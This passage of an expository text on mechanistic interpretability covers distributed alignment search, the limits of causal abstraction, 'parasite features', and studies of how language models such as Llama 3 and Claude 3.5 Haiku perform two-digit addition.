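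Geiger and colleagues give a network for this task that is small enough to follow by hand. It has four inputs, each 0 or 1, two hidden layers of four neurons, and one output. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of values from the layer before and replaces a negative result with 0. If the inputs are $x_1$ to $x_4$, the first hidden layer is

$$a_1 = \max(0,\ x_1 - x_2), \quad a_2 = \max(0,\ x_2 - x_1)$$

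$$a_3 = \max(0,\ x_3 - x_4), \quad a_4 = \max(0,\ x_4 - x_3)$$

The second hidden layer combines these values:

$$b_1 = \max(0,\ a_1 + a_2 - a_3 - a_4), \quad b_3 = a_1 + a_2$$

$$b_2 = \max(0,\ a_3 + a_4 - a_1 - a_2), \quad b_4 = a_3 + a_4$$

The output is

$$y = \max\big(0,\ b_1 + b_2 - 0.99\,b_3 - 0.99\,b_4\big)$$

In the first hidden layer, two neurons compare the first pair and two compare the second. Both neurons for a pair are 0 if its inputs match, and one of them is 1 if they differ. Write $d_1$ for the sum of the first two neurons and $d_2$ for the sum of the last two. The output then simplifies to

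$$y = \max\big(0,\ |d_1 - d_2| - 0.99\,(d_1 + d_2)\big)$$

An output of 0 means "alike" and anything above 0 means "unlike". If exactly one pair differs, $y$ is 1 − 0.99 = 0.01. If both differ, the second term outweighs the first and $y$ is 0.

The base input is 1, 0, 1, 1. Its first pair differs and its second matches, so the right answer is "unlike". The source input is 0, 0, 0, 1, whose second pair differs, and it produces the values 0, 0, 0, 1 in the first hidden layer. We run the base input again, but replace the values of the last two neurons in that layer with those from the source.

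| | Ordinary run | Run with the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Input | 1, 0, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 1, 1 |
| First hidden layer | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0, 1 |
| Second hidden layer | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 1, 1 |
| Output | 0.01 | 0 |
| Answer | Unlike | Alike |

The algorithm makes the same prediction. If the first comparison gives "different" and we change the second to "different" as well, the pairs are alike. The network also matches the algorithm on every other swap of this kind, because its later layers use the first hidden layer only through $d_1$ and $d_2$.

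The test would fail if our alignment map assigned only the third neuron to the second comparison, because the swap would copy a 0 onto a 0 and the network would still answer "unlike".

### Looking for a rotation

Trained networks rarely keep each intermediate result in its own neuron. Suppose a network for the same task codes "same" as 1 and "different" as −1, and let $u$ be the result for the first pair and $v$ the result for the second. One neuron holds $A = u - v$ and another holds $B = u + v$, but no neuron holds $u$ or $v$ alone. The later layers answer "alike" when $|B| > |A|$.

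| First pair | Second pair | A | B | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same | Same | 0 | 2 | Alike |
| Same | Different | 2 | 0 | Unlike |
| Different | Same | −2 | 0 | Unlike |
| Different | Different | 0 | −2 | Alike |

Take the third row as the base and the second row as the source. If we replace only the base's result for the second pair with the source's, both pairs differ and the answer should be "alike". But copying $A$, $B$ or both from the source gives "unlike". We have to compute $u = (A+B)/2$ and $v = (B-A)/2$, replace $v$, and convert back to $A$ and $B$. This gives $A = 0$ and $B = -2$, and the network answers "alike". The conversion from $A$ and $B$ to $u$ and $v$ is a rotation by 45° with a change of scale.

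With hundreds of neurons, nobody could guess the right rotation. Distributed alignment search finds one by training:

1. Choose a layer, and decide how many rotated coordinates each variable of the algorithm gets.
2. Pick a base and a source, and use the algorithm to work out what answer the swap should produce.
3. Rotate the network's activations for both inputs, copy the chosen coordinates from the source to the base, rotate back, and let the network finish.
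4. Adjust the rotation to bring the network's answer closer to the algorithm's, and repeat with other pairs. The network's own weights stay fixed.

The researchers then measure the accuracy on pairs that played no part in the training.

The method succeeded on a network trained for the two-pairs task. Geiger and colleagues report that researchers had found no sets of neurons that matched the three-comparison algorithm, but that a rotation within a layer was enough to reveal it. Sutter, Minder and colleagues repeated the experiment on a network with three hidden layers of 16 neurons in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025). Assigning individual neurons to the variables generally gave the worst match. Rotations did much better, although accuracy fell substantially in the third layer.

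A rotation can rearrange information but cannot compute much, so these matches are good evidence that the network kept the two comparisons separate. As with probes, though, a powerful enough map might produce the match by itself. The algorithm supplies the right answers during training, so the search favors any map that makes the algorithm look correct.

### Any network, any algorithm

Geiger and colleagues show how this could happen with a second circuit for the two-pairs task. This circuit checks whether the first pair matches and computes the final answer directly from all four inputs, without comparing the second pair separately. But those two results determine whether the second pair matches. For example, if the first pair matches and the final answer is "unlike", the second pair must differ. So a map can make the circuit appear to run all three comparisons.

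But the interventions become stranger. To change the first comparison from "same" to "different" without changing the second, we also have to replace the rule for the final answer with one that returns "alike" exactly when the second pair differs. It is hard to say whether this circuit runs the three-comparison algorithm, and the definition of causal abstraction does not settle the question until we specify which maps we allow.

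Sutter, Minder and colleagues proved what happens if we allow every map that can be reversed. Any network then matches any algorithm for its task, provided that five assumptions hold:

- The possible inputs can be listed one after another, as all finite texts can.
- No layer loses information, so two different inputs never produce the same activations.
- From every layer, some activations lead to each possible answer.
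- The network has room for the algorithm. We can assign a neuron to each variable in the right order and have at least one left over in every layer.
- The network solves the task.

These are mild assumptions for a language model. The second may sound demanding, but the researchers show that a transformer with random weights satisfies it with probability one, if we ignore rounding. (The hand-built network above does not satisfy it, since the pairs 0, 0 and 1, 1 produce identical activations.)

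Suppose a network meets the assumptions and answers two-digit addition problems from a stored table. We can still match it to column addition. Because no layer loses information, the activations for 36 + 59 identify both numbers, so our map can compute the carry from them even if the network never does. The map then puts the carry in one coordinate and everything else about the problem in the others.

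Now we change the carry from 1 to 0. No real sum has this combination of coordinates, so we can choose which activations the map converts it back to. We choose activations that make the network answer 85, which exist by the third assumption. The network passes the test, but the carry affects the answer only because of how we chose the map.

This is a stronger version of Putnam's argument about the rock, since the match holds for every input and survives interventions on separate variables. It is less of a problem in practice, because the theorem guarantees only that a suitable map exists, and finding it can be hard. One algorithm for the two-pairs task copies the first object and does everything else in a single step. When the researchers tried to match it to their trained network, even a flexible non-linear map scored around 50% (chance level) on new swaps. The map could reach over 99% on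 a training set of 1,000 swaps, but no more than 55% on one of 1.28 million. The researchers suspect the map was too small to fit a function as complicated as the one in their proof.

### An untrained model that seems to track names

For other algorithms, the search succeeded when it should have failed. The researchers gave language models sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to". The right continuation is "Juana", the person who isn't giving the mango.

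The tested algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records the order of the names. The answer is the first name if the order is Juana, Kristi, Kristi, and the second if it is Juana, Kristi, Juana. Replacing the variable's value in a sentence of the first kind with its value from a sentence of the second kind should change the answer from "Juana" to "Kristi".

The models came from Pythia, a family of open language models with saved copies from throughout training, and had between 31 million and 410 million weights. Only the two larger models learned the task. Sutter, Minder and colleagues searched for a match with a non-linear map, a small reversible neural network that they trained on about a million swaps. The map reached 100% interchange-intervention accuracy even on untrained models with random weights.

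The theorem doesn't cover this result, because its fifth assumption is that the model can do the task, and these models can't. The explanation is probably similar, though. A random transformer still passes on information about its input, and the map learned to extract the order of the names and find activations that led to the right name. In the two-pairs task, the most powerful maps likewise scored over 80% on untrained networks.

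A perfect score from such a map is therefore no evidence that a model runs the algorithm. But the same experiments suggest that the complexity of the map matters. As the model with 410 million weights trained, simpler and simpler maps were enough for a perfect match. Linear maps, which include rotations, came close to a perfect match only once the model was fully trained, and their accuracy rose roughly in step with the model's accuracy. These results might suggest that researchers should use only linear maps.

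### A neuron with no outgoing connections

Linear maps can also mislead. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, start with a rule that no English speaker follows, in which a man takes a singular verb and a woman takes a plural one:

- The man next to the counter **is**
- The woman next to the counter **are**

A competent language model doesn't follow such a rule, but its activations contain a direction that controls whether the next verb is singular or plural. Suppose we add a neuron whose value is −1 if the subject is male and +1 if the subject is female. The neuron has no outgoing connections, so it can't affect any output.

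A swap can nevertheless connect the neuron to the verb. Write the relevant activations as a pair $(g, n)$, where $g$ is the gender neuron and $n$ is the position along the number direction. The model writes "is" when $n$ is negative and "are" when it is positive. Both subjects are singular, so "the man" might give (−1, −0.5) and "the woman" (1, −0.5). If we rotate the axes by 45° and swap a single coordinate, the new activations are

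$$h_{\text{new}} = h_{\text{base}} + \big(r \cdot (h_{\text{source}} - h_{\text{base}})\big)\, w$$

where both $r$ and $w$ are the diagonal direction (0.71, 0.71). The swap measures the difference between source and base along $r$ and then moves the base along $w$. The difference between "the woman" and "the man" is (2, 0), so the base moves by (1, 1) and ends up at (0, 0.5). The model now writes "are". Gender seems to control the verb, although nothing in the model connects them.

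Sutter, Yao and colleagues call this a parasite feature. It joins a direction that sorts the inputs to an unrelated direction that steers the output. A rotation must use the same direction for $r$ and $w$, so it works only if the first signal is strong compared with the second. If singular subjects had $n = -3$, the swap above would raise $n$ only to −2, and the model would still write "is". A general linear map can use different directions for $r$ and $w$. With $r = (1, 0)$ and $w = (1, 2)$, the base moves from (−1, −3) to (1, 1), and the model writes "are".

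They prove that a linear map can always do this if the two directions exist and the inputs are well enough separated. The effect must be large enough to move a male subject past the threshold when the source is female, but small enough that a swap between two men, whose activations differ slightly, does not do the same. They prove a similar result for rotations under stricter conditions.

Such a parasite could make the unused carry from the last section appear to be used. That network combined an estimate of 92 with a last digit of 5 to answer 95, and changing the carry alone had no effect. But suppose our map joins the carry to the estimate, so that changing the carry from 1 to 0 also lowers the estimate to 82. The network then answers 85, the nearest number ending in 5, and appears to run column addition. A parasite can therefore hide the fact that a network holds a value without using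 it, which interchange interventions were supposed to detect.

### Parasites in real models

The first experiment tested the made-up verb rule on unmodified models. Sutter, Yao and colleagues trained their maps on 400 pairs of sentences and tested them on 50 new ones. They compared rotations with a slightly larger class of maps, which rotate the activations and then stretch them within two of the rotated dimensions.

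In Pythia-1b, the main model, the larger class controlled the verb more strongly than rotations did. In Qwen2-1.5B, the best swap shifted the odds between the singular and plural verbs by a factor of about 17 in the intended direction, compared with about 8 for the best rotation. In GPT-2 Medium, the factors were about 12 for the best swap and 13 for the best rotation, so the rotation did just as well. For comparison, swapping the real feature, whether the subject is singular or plural, shifted the odds in Pythia-1b by a factor of about 74.

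This parasite is easy to detect, because the model already writes "is" after "the woman" without any swap. The second experiment is more worrying because it involves a plausible algorithm. Llama 3.1 8B gets over 99% of two-digit sums right, and an earlier benchmark for interpretability methods included the hypothesis that it uses a carry. The ones column carries in 27 + 64 = 91 but not in 18 + 11 = 29. If the model uses column addition, copying the carry from the second sum into the first should change its answer from 91 to 81.

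Earlier work had found no rotation that matched the carry in Llama. By also allowing a stretch, Sutter, Yao and colleagues found a map that let them change the answer as column addition predicts, which by the usual standard counts as finding the carry. The map worked best at layer 20, and they tested it on 1,000 new examples.

Several further tests cast doubt on this:

- **Other amounts.** The researchers searched for maps that would make a change in the carry raise or lower the answer by some other amount, from 1 to 9. All of them worked, with an accuracy of at least 96.6%. No sensible method of addition lowers a sum by 3 when a carry disappears.
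- **Removal.** They removed the two dimensions that the map used from the activations. Llama's accuracy on addition fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%. Removing two random dimensions left it at 99.12% on average.
- **Geometry.** They moved ordinary prompts around within the two dimensions and recorded how the answers changed. Sums with and without a carry separated along one diagonal, but the answer changed along the other. For real agreement between subjects and verbs, the prompts already lay in the regions that produced their verbs.

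The test with other amounts is the most informative. A map of this kind would reach a high score for a change of 10 whether or not Llama uses a carry, so that score is almost no evidence either way. Llama could still have a carry in a form that these maps miss.

The removal test is less clear, because the drop was small but larger than random removals usually caused, and models can sometimes compensate for a missing part. The gender case is also a clearer example of a parasite than the carry. Sutter, Yao and colleagues count two directions as independent if they concern unrelated things in the training data, such as a subject's sex and a verb's number. A carry and a change of ten are related in every sum that carries, so whether the carry is a parasite depends on the further tests.

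### Restricting the maps

One reply to the theorem is to allow only simple maps. Rotations and other linear maps can't carry out the proof's elaborate construction, and in the name task they came close to a perfect match only on the trained model. But Sutter, Minder and colleagues could not find a principled reason to allow only linear maps. Even these sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, which suggests that they too had learned part of the task.

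A strict limit could also hide real variables. Geiger and colleagues describe small recurrent networks that repeat a sequence of symbols. These networks store each symbol as a direction and its position in the sequence as a distance along that direction, so no rotation can separate the two. Geiger and colleagues know of no variable in a large pretrained language model that is non-linear in this way, but Sutter, Yao and colleagues see growing evidence for non-linear representations. If Llama represented the carry non-linearly, researchers who used only rotations would miss it.

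Parasite features greatly weaken this reply. Linear maps can create them, and the result for GPT-2 Medium suggests that rotations sometimes can too. A stricter limit would make parasites rarer, but we still couldn't tell whether a particular match was one. It seems better to report what else the same kind of map can match, as the researchers did when they tried changes of 1 to 9. This check serves the same purpose as a control task for a probe, and the carry in Llama fails it.

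### New names and new nouns

Another reply is to test the map on inputs unlike those it was trained on. The theorem's proof relies on a kind of extreme overfitting, since the map has to fit every input and every swap exactly. The proof gives no reason to expect that a map trained on some inputs will work on others.

The name task supports this reply. In the main experiment, the test sentences were new, but the names in them had appeared in training. When the researchers tested with different names, they could no longer match the algorithm to the untrained model with 410 million weights. On the trained model, the non-linear map still matched perfectly, and a linear map matched reasonably well. So the map for the untrained model had learned something about particular names, whereas the trained model treated new names the same way as familiar ones.

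Sutter, Yao and colleagues ran a similar test on Llama. They gave it sentences such as "The breakfast was impressive and rewarding" and asked for the overall sentiment, which depends on the adjectives. They then trained a map to connect the sentiment to an irrelevant property, whether the sentence was about food or entertainment. When they tested the map on nouns and adjectives that weren't in its training data, a swap between the two topics still multiplied the odds of the intended answer over the other by about 37.

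New vocabulary did not expose the parasite because both of its parts generalise to new words. Llama groups breakfasts with banquets and concerts with festivals, and it has a direction that makes "positive" or "negative" more likely, so the map only had to connect those groups to that direction. An untrained model has no such groups, so new names exposed the false match there. Testing on new vocabulary therefore works well against maps that memorise but poorly against maps that connect the wrong things.

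A related check is whether a swap pushes the activations into a state the model never reaches on its own. This catches some false matches, but it can miss parasites. For example, the state that makes a model write "are" after "the man" may be normal, since real plural subjects could produce a similar one.

### Cheap implementation, costly explanation

Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem but don't think it is a disaster. In their view, a network implements an algorithm whenever some suitable map makes interventions on the network match interventions on the algorithm. The map lets us control the network in the algorithm's terms, which is about as much as we could want if we care about one fixed task and one fixed network. With unrestricted maps, every network may implement every algorithm, but few of these algorithms explain anything.

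They also require an explanation to help us predict new cases, as in their example of the child who matches shapes and faces. New cases can include the network's behaviour after further training. A map unrelated to how the network works probably won't help with such predictions.

Geiger and colleagues cite one success, in which researchers used only linear maps to locate variables in a language model that judged whether a price lay between two numbers. The researchers then gave the model variants of the task, such as ones with prices in Canadian dollars or Turkish lira. The variables helped predict when the model would answer correctly, even on variants that could mislead other methods. Roughly, the model succeeded when it applied the procedure it already used to the new question.

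This reply works best for parasite features, because the parasitic carry leads to wrong predictions. Nearly half of all pairs of last digits produce a carry, so if Llama relied on those two dimensions to carry, removing them should have spoiled a large share of its sums, but its accuracy fell by only 0.3 percentage points. On this view, Llama implements column addition in the weak sense that the two match, but the match does not explain how Llama adds.

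People who say that a model runs column addition normally mean that the carry helps produce the answer in ordinary sums. If we accept the reply, a high interchange-intervention accuracy no longer supports that claim by itself. Predicting more swaps of the same kind isn't enough either, because the sentiment parasite correctly predicted the effect of swaps on words it had not been trained on. The map has to predict something that the search did not train it to produce, such as which sums the model gets wrong when a part is missing or which variants of a task the model can handle.

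## How large language models add two numbers

Llama 3.1 8B gets nearly all two-digit sums right. Researchers seemed to find a carry inside it, but that finding failed their further checks, which leaves open how the model adds. Several teams have examined the internals of Llama and similar models, and their descriptions of the method range from trigonometry to a bag of heuristics.

Most of these studies use models with a separate token for every number up to a few hundred (up to 999 in Llama). When such a model reads "36+59=", it receives 36 and 59 as single tokens rather than as digits, and it has to produce "95" in one forward pass. To add column by column, it would first have to recover the digits.

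### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, tested three models on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J got 80.5% right, Pythia-6.9B 77.2% and Llama 3.1 8B 98.0%. They first examined how a model represents a single number. In GPT-J's activations after the first layer, the value along one direction increases roughly linearly with the number. Values along other directions repeat as the number increases, most clearly every 2, 5 and 10. Kantamneni and Tegmark added a period of 100 to this list because our number system is decimal.

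Each repeating quantity can be drawn as a circle, as in the network for addition modulo 113. On the circle with period 10, each step of one is a turn of 36°, so 9, 59 and 99 share a point. A circle that also moves along a line makes a helix. The full description of a number $a$ has nine values, one for the line and two for each circle:

$$a, \quad \cos\frac{2\pi a}{T}, \quad \sin\frac{2\pi a}{T} \qquad (T = 2, 5, 10, 100)$$

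To test whether GPT-J uses this helix, the researchers gave it sums such as 12+59 and replaced the activations for 12 with those the nine values predict for 36. They then measured how much the score of "95", the answer to 36+59, rose. At the best layer, it rose by 7.21 on average, compared with 8.34 with the real activations for 36 and 6.13 with a general-purpose summary of the same size. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no such effect, so the formula is not so flexible that it would fit any data.

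Adding two numbers now means adding angles. On the circle with period 10, 36 is at 216° and 59 is at 324°. These add up to 540°, which is the same as 180°, the position of every number that ends in 5. On the circle with period 100 they add up to 342°, the position of 95. Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that GPT-J does this in four steps:

1. The first layers place each number on the helix, at that number's own token.
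2. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy both helices to the last position.
3. MLP layers 14 to 18 turn them into a helix for the sum.
4. MLP layers 19 to 27 read the new helix and raise the scores of answers that match it.

The account explains the typical size of GPT-J's mistakes. The table shows scores for some candidate answers to 36+59, based on how close each is to 95 on each circle, with all circles weighted equally.

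| Candidate | Periods 2, 5 and 10 | Period 100 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95 | 3.00 | 1.00 | 4.00 |
| 94 or 96 | 0.12 | 1.00 | 1.12 |
| 90 or 100 | −1.00 | 0.95 | −0.05 |
| 85 or 105 | 3.00 | 0.81 | 3.81 |

The closest competing answers differ from the correct one by exactly ten, and over 70% of GPT-J's wrong numerical answers were off by ten. A column adder that dropped carries would also give answers ten too low, but only when the last digits add up to ten or more. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that GPT-J's answers were not significantly more likely to be ten too low in those cases. They therefore attribute the errors to the last step, in which the model reads the answer off the helix.

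They also suggest why a model would use circles. They fitted a straight line to GPT-J's number codes and added numbers by their positions along it. The line matched the codes almost perfectly, but this method got fewer than 20% of the sums below 100 right, compared with over 80% for GPT-J, because tiny errors in position were enough to give a neighbouring answer.

They could not isolate the calculation in step 3, but they suspect that the MLP layers use the same trigonometric identities as the modular network. The helix for the sum also fitted Llama's activations less well than those of the other two models. They think that Llama may use other methods in addition to adding angles.

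### A bag of heuristics

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) also studied GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, along with versions of Llama 3 with 8 and 70 billion weights, on all four arithmetic operations with numbers up to 300. They found the parts of each model that affected the answer by swapping in activations from other problems. In the smaller Llama, six attention heads were enough for addition. Three of them copy the first number, the operator and the second number to the last position, where the MLP layers do most of the remaining computation.

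About 200 neurons in each of those layers (1.5% of the total) were enough to get the answers right. The researchers plotted how strongly each neuron responded to every pair of numbers, and many of the plots showed a simple pattern. For example, one neuron that is active for 226 − 68 responds to subtractions with a result between 150 and 180, and raises the scores of answers in that range. Others respond when the first number is even, when a number has certain digits, or when the two numbers are equal. Each neuron makes the right answer a little more likely, and together they usually give it the highest score.

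An automatic procedure matched 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation to at least one rule, but the test was lenient. A neuron could match any of hundreds of rules, and it counted as a match if the problems that most activated it overlapped by 60% with the problems the rule covers.

The ablations are better evidence. Accuracy was 95% before any neurons were removed. Removing all the neurons for one rule reduced it by an average of 29% on problems the rule covers, and by less on others. The researchers also chose neurons separately for each problem, using only the rules that should apply to it. In Pythia, removing 25 of these neurons per layer reduced accuracy to nearly zero, while removing the same number of randomly chosen important neurons reduced it much less.

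Saved copies of Pythia from training show that its rules built up gradually, without a late switch like the one in the modular network. The rules that lasted to the end already accounted for most of the model's performance in the earlier copies.

The account is weakest at explaining mistakes. On average, the problems a model got wrong had more matching neurons than the ones it got right, although we would expect fewer if it failed because no rule covered a problem. The neurons' combined push towards the right answer was only slightly weaker on the problems it got wrong. So far, the account that answers come from many small votes can barely predict which problems the model will get wrong.

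### Rough size and last digit

Anthropic's researchers studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 without deciding in advance what kind of rule to look for. They trained a substitute for the model's MLP layers, made of 30 million features. Each feature is active on only a few inputs, which makes it easier to interpret. They then traced which active features influenced which others as the model produced its answer.

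The trace has two main paths. On the first, features for "about 36" and "about 60" activate a feature for a sum near 92. On the second, features for numbers ending in 6 and in 9 activate a feature for that pair of endings, which activates a feature for sums ending in 5. Together, the two paths favour 95.

The feature for the pair of endings works like one entry in a table of one-digit sums. There is a mathematical reason for this intermediate step. An ordinary neuron adds up a contribution $f(a)$ from the first number and $g(b)$ from the second, and is active if the total is positive. Suppose that it is active for 1+4 and 2+3. Then

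$$[f(1)+g(4)] + [f(2)+g(3)] = [f(1)+g(3)] + [f(2)+g(4)] > 0$$

so it must also be active for 1+3 or 2+4. No such neuron can pick out exactly the pairs that add up to 5. A first layer of neurons can recognise particular pairs, though, and a later neuron can then collect all the pairs with the same sum.

The researchers checked the trace by changing features in the model itself. When they suppressed the features for "ends in 6", Haiku answered 98, which keeps the tens digit and has the last digit of 9+9. By the same logic, suppressing "ends in 9" should have given 92, because 6+6 ends in 2, but Haiku answered 91. So they could predict which digit would change better than they could predict its new value.

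The same table entry is active in text that doesn't look like arithmetic, such as a table of astronomical observations where a measurement starts at minute 6 and lasts about 39 minutes. It is also active in a citation of volume 36 of a journal whose volumes count up from 1959, so the year should be 1995. When the researchers replaced the entry for 6 and 9 with the one for 9 and 9, the predicted year became 1998. This is the kind of evidence that Evans and Davies asked for, since changing one shared part produces matching changes in the answers across very different contexts.

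Haiku had described its method as column addition. The researchers repeated the trace on the conversational version of the question and found the same features as before, so the conversational setting had not caused the model to switch to column addition.

By the researchers' measure of error, the substitute misses about a fifth of the activity in Haiku's MLP layers. The method also takes as given where each attention head attends. The trace may therefore leave out other ways Haiku computes the answer.

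### When the first digit comes first

Some models split numbers into single digits, so they have to write the first digit of a sum before the others. *The Lookahead Limitation* (Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann, 2025) compares two of them, Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B, with Llama 3 8B, and proposes that the models look only one column ahead for a carry.

The sum of 147 and 255 is 402. The hundreds digits add up to 3, so the answer starts with 3 or 4, depending on whether the tens column carries. The tens digits add up to 9, so they carry only if the ones column does. It does, because 7+5 is 12, but a model that uses only the tens digits can't detect this. Under the proposed rule, the model then picks at random and writes 3 half the time. For 147+293, the tens digits add up to 13, so they carry whatever happens in the ones column.

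A transformer can represent the full carry rule, which involves checking the next column to the right whenever a column adds up to 9, but these models seem to have learned only the rule's first step.

Probes support this. While Mistral and Gemma were writing the first digit, a linear probe predicted the answer's last digit with at most 24% accuracy, but predicted the middle digit much better. The researchers also wrote five sets of 100 sums with different patterns of carries. The models did poorly on the first digit in the two sets where the tens digits add up to 9, and did well in the other three.

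The overall accuracy figures are less convincing. Two digits can have 19 different sums, from 0 to 18, and the rule is uncertain about only one of them, so Baeumel and colleagues predict that it gets the first digit right this often:

$$\frac{18 \times 1 + 1 \times 0.5}{19} = 97.4\%$$

Gemma scored 97.1% and Mistral 94.6%, or 98.0% and 97.5% when the prompt included a solved example. The calculation treats all 19 sums as equally common, but 9 is the most common, coming from 10 of the 100 possible pairs of digits. With random digits, the rule should therefore score about 95%. Gemma did better than that, so it must resolve more than half of the uncertain cases correctly, and it may sometimes look further ahead.

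Adding more numbers makes the rule less reliable, because the carry can be larger. In 186+261+198+256, the tens digits add up to 28, and the ones column could carry up to 3. The tens column therefore carries 2 or 3, and the tens digits alone don't determine which. With four numbers, the carry is uncertain in this way for 30% of digit combinations. The models' accuracy did fall as the researchers added more numbers.

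Llama 3 writes a three-digit answer as one token, so this problem doesn't arise within short sums, but it can still arise between tokens. In *Arithmetic Without Numbers*, Videla gave a Llama model four consecutive 15-digit numbers and had it continue the sequence. After 314582706999999, the next number is 314582707000000, which requires a carry through two three-digit tokens. Even in the best setting, the model got only 18.75% of such cases right, and it usually just repeated the last number. The model may have been copying instead of counting, so this result is only a hint about how it adds.

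### Four stages in Llama 3

*Addition in Four Movements* (Yan, 2025) used linear probes to find at which of Llama 3 8B Instruct's 32 layers different kinds of information become readable. For the last stage, Yan applied the model's unembedding to each layer to see which token it would predict.

| Stage | What could be read | Where |
|---|---|---|
| Form of the sum | Whether it is a+b, b+a or a+a | Almost always by layer 14 |
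| Calculation | The carries and the sum | Almost always by layer 19 |
| Digits of the result | Ones, tens and hundreds separately | Reliably after about layer 28 |
| Answer | The correct token ranked first | First reached in layers 23 to 31 |

Yan sees this order as a sign of structured computation, though not necessarily of the column addition taught in school. Being able to read the carry with a probe suggests column addition but doesn't establish it, because a probe can find a carry that the model never uses. Yan accepts that the evidence is only correlational.

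The order of the middle stages is also doubtful. The probes for the sum chose among ten answers, such as 500 to 509, that differ only in their last digit. They could therefore read the last digit of these sums by layer 19, long before the probes for separate digits became reliable. The separate-digit probes had about a quarter as many examples for each answer and a wider range of sums, which may explain the delay better than a separate stage would.

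The evidence for when the calculation itself happens is stronger. In the version of Llama 3 that Nikankin and colleagues studied, probes could decode the answer from layer 16 onwards.

### Six months after August

*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) tested how Llama 3.1 8B calculates with months, weekdays and hours. It found that to work out what comes six months after August, Llama adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 to February. Llama does not get the answer by turning the twelve-point circle on which language models place the months, though a model could do it that way.

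They searched for rotations that isolate the starting month, the number of months to add and the answer. Just before the MLP of layer 18, swapping either input changed Llama's answer as expected in over 95% of cases. Just after it, swapping the starting month worked about 80 percentage points less often, and swapping the answer worked almost every time. Layer 18 therefore appears to combine the inputs.

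Such a search can produce a false match, as the parasite features showed. But the researchers also tested a prediction that they had not trained the rotations to satisfy. They had found the relevant activations separately for sums and for months. When they copied the activations for "6+8=" into a question about months, Llama tended to answer "February". When they copied activations from a question about months into a sum, Llama gave the predicted number in over 60% of cases and never gave a month.

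Llama gets many questions like "What month is twenty months after October?" wrong. When the researchers copied its activations from such questions into its processing of an addition problem, Llama gave the correct total in 63% of cases. For the October question, that total is 30 (10 + 20). So Llama had often added correctly but failed to convert the total into the right month, which here is June.

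Copying from a question about months sometimes gave 114 instead of 14, and the researchers count these answers as successes. The helix account can explain this mistake, because 14 and 114 lie at the same point on every circle whose period divides 100.

In layer 18, 28 neurons, or 0.2% of the MLP, account for most of the layer's contribution to addition. Removing them cut accuracy on ordinary sums from 95% to 24%, while removing all the other neurons in that MLP cut it only to 86%. Each of the 28 responds to the sum with a period of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100, and writes to directions in the residual stream with the same period. Two of them track whether the sum is odd or even. Without these two, Llama assigned more probability to neighbouring answers of the wrong parity.

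This partly fills the gap that Kantamneni and Tegmark left. The angle-addition identities require products such as $\cos\alpha\cos\beta$, and Llama's neurons, unlike GPT-J's, multiply two readings of the stream. In questions about dates and times, about 17 of the 28 neurons take one number from each reading. But in ordinary sums, all of them take both numbers from both readings, so it is less clear how the multiplication helps there.

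Feucht and colleagues could steer Llama's answers by moving the activations around the circles, but only after making the circles ten times larger than normal, so these directions may not fully control the result. They did not study how Llama turns 14 into February.

Yudin (2026), in *Algorithms in a real LLM*, reproduced the circles and the steering, then removed all twelve directions that define the circles in layer 18. Accuracy fell only from 92% to 86% on sums and from 69% to 67% on weekdays. Yudin concludes that Llama keeps several copies of the same code, alongside methods that don't use circles. But when Yudin trained new probes on the same layer and removed the directions they found, accuracy on weekdays fell to about 25%. Yudin doesn't explain the difference, so it is hard to tell how much of Llama's ability depends on any one set of directions. Yudin also removed such directions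 from eight layers at once, and weekday accuracy was still 29%, twice the level of chance. This is better evidence that Llama has another way to get the answer.

### One mechanism or several?

These accounts overlap. A neuron that responds to sums ending in 5 follows both one of Nikankin and colleagues' digit patterns and a wave with period 10. The two paths in Haiku also fit the helix, whose line and largest circle give the rough size and whose smaller circles give the last digit.

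The angle account and the local-rule account don't overlap completely. A neuron that follows a wave with period 100 and responds to results from 150 to 180 should also respond from 50 to 80 and from 250 to 280. One that responds only from 150 to 180 is following a local rule. Nikankin and colleagues classed many neurons as responding to a single range, and Anthropic's researchers found features for sums that begin with particular digits, which the four circles don't describe. The angle account is therefore incomplete, at least for Llama and Haiku.

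The accounts disagree about whether the model combines the partial results into a shared code for the sum. Nikankin and colleagues describe an unordered collection of rules, many of which directly raise the scores of answers. If the model had only rules of this kind, a rule that favours the token "14" would not help it answer "February". The experiments with months are strong evidence that Llama first builds a code for 14, which later layers can turn into either "14" or "February".

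I would therefore not call the whole method a bag of heuristics, though it contains some.

The model computes intermediate values that thousands of sums share, and it combines them in a fixed order. For numbers that fit in one token, this is an algorithm with imprecise steps, much like finding a sum's rough size and last digit separately. It is not column addition, and these studies give no evidence that it extends to arbitrarily long numbers.

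A more selective swap could test this reading. For 36+59 in Llama, researchers could replace only the parts of the sum's code with periods 2, 5 and 10, using values from a sum that ends in 8. If the model combines a last digit with a rough size, it should answer 98, the nearest number to 95 that ends in 8. In that case, the swap should also work at normal strength for almost every pair of numbers, including pairs that the researchers left out when they fitted the circles. If the model relies on a patchwork of local rules, the swap should work for some ranges of numbers and fail for others. Feucht and colleagues moved all the relevant circles together, at ten times the normal size. Anthropic's researchers changed the last digit alone, but on only a few prompts, and one answer was 91 instead of 92.

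The result might not hold for other models. GPT-J, Pythia, Mistral, Gemma, Llama 3 and Claude 3.5 Haiku all date from 2024 or earlier. A model that reads and writes single digits also can't use the one-token method without first assembling the digits into numbers. Gemma and Llama may have learned different procedures even if both answer 402 to 147+255.

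## Recovering a whole program, and whether it is the only one

The studies of Llama and Haiku found parts of a method for addition, such as a code for the sum and an entry for 6 and 9, but none produced a program that someone could run in place of the network. *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (Huang, Bakalova and colleagues, 2026) produced such programs for much smaller transformers. Its method starts from the weights, whereas many of the tests described so far check the activations for an algorithm guessed in advance, such as column addition.

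### From weights to a program

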